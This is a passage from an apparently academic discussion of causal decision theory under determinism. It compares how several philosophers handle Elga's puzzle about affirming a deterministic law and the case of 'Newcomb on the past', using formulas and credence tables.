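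$$U_R(A) = \sum_{K} Cr(K \mid \text{not } X_A)\,V(A \text{ and } K)$$

Here X_A is the proposition that one of the states crossed out for A obtains. The only state not crossed out for betting is the one in which the claim is false, so betting is worth −10 and refusing is worth 0.

In Suzie's case, the theory excludes the $10 prize for Bet 1 and the $10 loss for Bet 2. Bet 1 is then worth −1 and Bet 2 is worth 1, although Bet 1 is better in each column of the table. Dominance reasoning therefore does not apply in such cases under this theory, but it still applies in Newcomb's problem, because the demon could be wrong without breaking any law.

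The theory does not by itself tell Frank to affirm D. He knows that if D is true, the laws rule out one of his answers, but he doesn't know which, so he can't eliminate either. Sandgren and Williamson therefore offer two other ways to get the right answer about D, one using impossible worlds and the other using the word "actually".

It is also unclear how confident someone has to be before she crosses anything out. In "Newcomb on the past", Frank is only 90% confident that keeping his hand down would break the laws if H were true. If he crosses out only what he is certain would break them, he should keep his hand down. He should still do so if he becomes 99.9999% confident of D, but not if he becomes certain of it. Sandgren and Williamson reply that becoming certain may matter because it turns something very unlikely into something impossible. They also consider a threshold below certainty,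 but any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and they do not choose between the two approaches.

Kment starts from what Frank would do if he knew every fact that his decision does not causally affect. Kment calls an option's value given all these facts its real value. If the facts include deterministic laws and the complete past, they allow only one of Frank's answers, so the other does not have a real value. Kment therefore evaluates each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

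The implication for Frank depends on what he thinks is true if D is false. Suppose he thinks that other deterministic laws hold in that case. The unaffected facts then allow an answer only if he gives it, so assuming that they allow it amounts to assuming that he gives it. The calculation therefore agrees with EDT, and affirming wins by 0.9 to 0.1.

Now suppose he thinks that both answers are open if D is false. Let q be his credence that he will affirm D, independent of whether D is true. The facts allow him to affirm D if D is true and he affirms it (0.9q), or if D is false (0.1). They allow him to deny it if D is true and he denies it (0.9(1 − q)), or if D is false. So

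$$U(\text{affirm}) = \frac{0.9q}{0.9q + 0.1}, \qquad U(\text{deny}) = \frac{0.1}{0.9(1 - q) + 0.1}$$

| Credence that he will affirm D | Affirm | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | **0.101** |
| 0.5 | **0.818** | 0.182 |
| 0.99 | 0.899 | **0.917** |

Affirming D is better for most values of q, but not for the highest. If Frank is almost sure he will affirm D, then assuming that he could deny it means assuming that D is probably false, which makes denial look good. Kment agrees with Ahmed that Frank should affirm D in some versions of the case, but not in all. The result in the last row is still awkward for someone who wants to speak truly, because firmly intending to affirm D would give him a reason not to.

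A causal theorist may object more strongly to what Kment's theory implies about Newcomb's problem. On his theory, a chooser who assumes that the unaffected facts determine her choice should follow EDT, so someone who is certain of determinism should take only the blue box, even if she has no idea what the laws are. Kment accepts that his theory conflicts with standard CDT about some versions of the problem and argues that the dominance principle used to justify taking both boxes needs to be restricted.

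### Letting the question decide what stays fixed

McNamara thinks the mistake is to use one standard of similarity for every decision. In ordinary speech, what people hold fixed when they consider a counterfactual depends on the context. For example, "If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" sounds true when the subject is modern weapons, but "he would have used catapults" sounds true when the subject is the technology Caesar had.

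What stays fixed also depends on what causes what. McNamara discusses an example by Sidney Morgenbesser in which you decline a bet on heads while a fair coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads. "If you had accepted, you would have won" seems true, because accepting the bet would not have affected the coin. "If I had tossed a different coin, you would have won" does not seem true, because the choice of coin does affect the result.

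On McNamara's theory, the context of a decision raises a question, such as how much money is in the blue box, and this question must have the same answer in the actual world and in the nearest world where the agent acts differently. The agent's options must not causally affect the answer, and each possible answer must be compatible with every option. When Frank has to affirm or deny D, the question is whether D is true. The answer is the same whatever he says, so affirming D is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. If someone asks him about the past instead, the theory can hold the past fixed and let the laws vary, so it also gives the right verdict in "Betting on History". Elga briefly suggested an approach of this kind.

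Bets on the past are harder for the theory because they raise two questions. In "Newcomb on the past", Frank could ask whether H is true, and whatever the answer, keeping his hand down is better by T. But he could also ask whether D is true. If it is, he gets M by raising his hand and only T by keeping it down. He can't hold both answers fixed, because together they may rule out one of his options.

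When two questions compete in this way, McNamara holds neither answer fixed, so it is indeterminate which world is nearest. In effect, he picks one at random from the worlds in which the agent takes the option, giving likelier worlds a greater chance. The probability that a given outcome would follow the act then equals the agent's credence in that outcome given the act, so his theory agrees with EDT. McNamara applies this reasoning to a bet like Suzie's. In "Newcomb on the past", it favours raising one's hand.

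This case differs only slightly from Newcomb's problem. Suppose the demon worked out its prediction from D and the exact state of the world. Whether D is true would then bear on the chooser's payoff just as it bears on Frank's. So it is unclear why she shouldn't also ask about D and take only the blue box.

The theory also can't help with Schwarz's hardest version of the puzzle, in which Frank has to affirm or deny "D and H". No question can have "D and H are both true" among its permitted answers, because that answer is incompatible with Frank's denying "D and H".

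### Credences that shift during the decision

Fusco rejects Elga's assumption that Frank has the same credences in both problems, because making a decision can change the agent's credences. In one of Fusco's examples, a woman in Hoboken can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. At first she is 75% confident that she will stay, and so 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken. Staying has an expected value of 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going has an expected value of 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes certain that the money is in Hoboken.

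In a second problem, a predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus. Going is now better by $5 whatever the prediction was. As she sets out, she becomes certain that the predictor foresaw that she would go and that she won't get the $20.

The agent begins both problems with the same credences but ends them with different ones. According to Fusco, Elga has shown only that no single set of credences held at the time of action can justify both of his verdicts. This doesn't rule out reaching both verdicts from the same initial credences. Frank could become confident of affirming D in the first problem and confident of keeping his hand down in the second.

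To see whether this helps, let q again be Frank's credence that he will affirm D. Using Lewis's standards, which hold H fixed, and the same assumptions about H as before, we get

$$EU(\text{affirm}) = 0.9q, \qquad EU(\text{deny}) = 0.9q + 0.1$$

| Credence that he will affirm D | Affirm | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | **0.19** |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | **0.55** |
| 1 | 0.90 | **1.00** |

Both values rise together as he becomes more confident of affirming D, so the shift in his credences never closes the gap.

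The result does not depend on these numbers. In the notation of Elga's table, affirming D is worth a and denying it is worth d + f. Holding H fixed makes d equal to a + b, so denial is better by b + f, or equally good if b and f are both 0.

Fusco's own condition on supposition requires Frank to hold H fixed, since he is certain that he can't influence the past. She grants for the sake of argument that he should affirm D, and tries to avoid taking sides on whether the past or the laws would have been different if he had done otherwise. Staying neutral is reasonable in the Hoboken examples, where the prizes depend only on the predictions, but it is harder in Frank's case, because what he wants depends on D itself.

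Fusco also combines the two problems. Suppose Frank gets $1,000 for keeping his hand down, $2,000 for a correct answer about D, and a large prize if H is true. Fusco thinks he should raise his hand. Since D is very probably true, raising his hand will very probably win him the $2,000, and it can't affect the large prize. Leaving that prize aside, raising his hand is worth 0.9 × 2,000 = $1,800 and keeping it down is worth 1,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = $1,200. This reasoning is attractive, but it holds both D and H fixed, and no supposition function limited to possible worlds can do that when D is more likely than not.

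### Impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren remove this limit. Following Daniel Nolan, they add impossible worlds in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but Frank gives the other answer. "If Frank had denied D, the past and the laws would have been the same" can then be true. In Elga's table, the combinations with zero probability can now have positive probabilities, and Frank can use his actual credences whichever act he supposes:

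| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing either act | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Affirming D is worth 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 and denying it is worth 0.1. In "Newcomb on the past", Frank's keeping his hand down is worth 501,000 and raising it is worth 500,000. He therefore gets both verdicts that Elga proved incompatible. If he is 90% confident of "D and H", he should affirm that too, because affirming it is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 0.1.

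This requires rules about which impossible worlds are near. Many philosophers assume that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one, and Williamson and Sandgren have to reject this assumption. They also need the nearest worlds to contain as few impossibilities as possible. A world in which Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly similar to ours, unlike a world in which every statement is true. Without such a limit, the nearest world in which Frank denies D might be one in which he also affirms it, and his affirmation would then be true.

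Schwarz had suggested something similar in *Decision-making under determinism*, using interventions instead of impossible worlds. Perhaps the laws specify what would happen if something replaced one event with another, even if the laws and the past together rule out the replacement. Suppose D and H are true, so that Frank is going to affirm D. If an intervention replaced his affirmation with a denial, he would speak falsely, because D is true and a denial means that D is false. His speaking falsely would follow from the meaning of his signal and the truth of D, and would not be an effect of the intervention.

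Schwarz also states the proposal in terms of conditional chance. If D and H are true, a denial has chance 0, but the chance of speaking falsely given a denial could still be 1. The usual definition of conditional chance divides by the chance of the condition, which is 0 here, so we would have to treat conditional chances as basic instead.

Schwarz worries that if D and H were true and Frank denied D, there would be a contradiction, since D and H entail that he affirms D. This raises the question of how much Frank should want a contradictory outcome. Williamson and Sandgren value an impossible world by the outcomes that obtain in it. This is easy to apply if Frank cares only about whether he speaks truly, and if the world contains no more contradictions than it has to. If he also cares about which answer he gives, it is less clear how to value a world in which the past and the laws determine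 one answer and he gives the other.

Impossible outcomes can also get too much weight. Suppose a physicist tells Frank that D, if true, determines that he will deny it. His credence in D is still 0.9, so on the table above he should still affirm it. But if he affirms it, he will have shown it to be false. Williamson and Sandgren solve this with the selective theory. Frank now knows that affirming D would break the laws if D is true, so he crosses out that combination. Affirming D is then worth 0 and denying it is worth 0.1.

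### The actual laws

Williamson and Sandgren's other suggestion uses only possible worlds but reinterprets what Frank is talking about. When scientists debate the laws, they are interested in the laws of this world, not those of worlds where people act differently. Frank's statement could therefore mean that the actual world obeys D. By Lewis's standards, D would have been false if Frank had denied it. But it would still have been true that *our* world obeys D, so his denial would have been false. Affirming D is again worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1.

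One can object that we are free to stipulate that Frank's statement is about whichever world he would be in. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this would not be a genuine decision. They require that the true dependency hypothesis would still be true whatever the agent did, and the stipulated version doesn't meet this requirement. They don't think it is a serious problem to give no advice about it.

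The reinterpretation works better for bets than for truth-telling. Suppose Frank affirms D and is right. In the nearest world where he denies D, he says that the actual laws are not D. He is talking about his own world, and what he says is true. Williamson and Sandgren concede that this is strange, since their theory still counts him as having lost. Someone who wants to speak truly presumably wants what he says in a situation to be true in that situation, and Frank's denial is. The theory therefore gets the right verdict by representing him as having a slightly different desire.

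The word "actually" also allows some odd bets. Suppose a bet costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. If you think you have a 20% chance of taking it, and hold this credence fixed, the bet is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = $78. But anyone who takes it is certain to lose $10. Williamson and Sandgren again need the selective theory to exclude the impossible prize.

### Is there a decision to make?

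James Joyce doubts that these problems are decisions of the usual kind. Sandgren and Williamson quote him as saying that when each state an agent considers entails a single act, she "is engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one", meaning that she is finding out what she will do rather than choosing it. Joyce doesn't conclude that determinism abolishes choice. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can describe the states as rain and no rain, neither of which entails what she does. The trouble arises when what the agent cares about depends on the deterministic facts, so she has to include them in the states.

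Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about such a fact should change whether someone is making a decision. They also imagine two people, Barbara and Ian, who can each take an option that loses 100 in one state and gains 200 in another. Both states determine that they take it. Barbara is practically certain of the first state and Ian of the second. If these are not decisions, decision theory treats the two alike by advising neither, although Ian clearly has a better reason to take the option.

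Frank's question about D does not obviously fit Joyce's description, because D entails an answer only together with the past. But Fusco explains Joyce's argument in a way that covers Frank too. If D is true, one of his answers is impossible, though he doesn't know which, so he couldn't have done better than he did. He can therefore ignore that possibility and consider only what to do if D is false, in which case he speaks truly by denying it. Schwarz notes that Joyce ends up defending denial.

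This is hard to accept for someone who wants to speak truly, because Frank would be setting aside the possibility he thinks 90% likely and answering as if D were false. Toby Solomon's view seems to have the same consequence. According to Williamson and Sandgren, Solomon thinks deliberation requires agents to reject the possibility of determinism, at least while they are making a decision. That may be harmless when Frank is choosing an umbrella, but when he is deciding what to say about D, it means assuming the answer.

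Gallow, by contrast, blames theories of supposition rather than CDT. The example of the glass of water on the lectern supports this diagnosis, because Lewis's standards seem to go wrong there even though nobody is making a decision. McNamara describes Gallow as proposing a new semantics for counterfactuals, but Elga's theorem would still apply if the new semantics provided a single supposition function limited to possible worlds.

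Schwarz's later view also concerns supposition. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he is tempted to say that there is no fact about what Frank should do, because it is undefined whether D and H would be true if Frank acted differently. If this is right, Schwarz's own intuition that Frank should affirm D is mistaken.

The gap could also spread to other decisions. The Frank who has devoted his career to D cares whether D is true, whatever he is deciding. Suppose it is undefined whether D would be true if he gave $1,000 to charity. Then the expected utility of giving is also undefined, and there is no fact about whether he should give.
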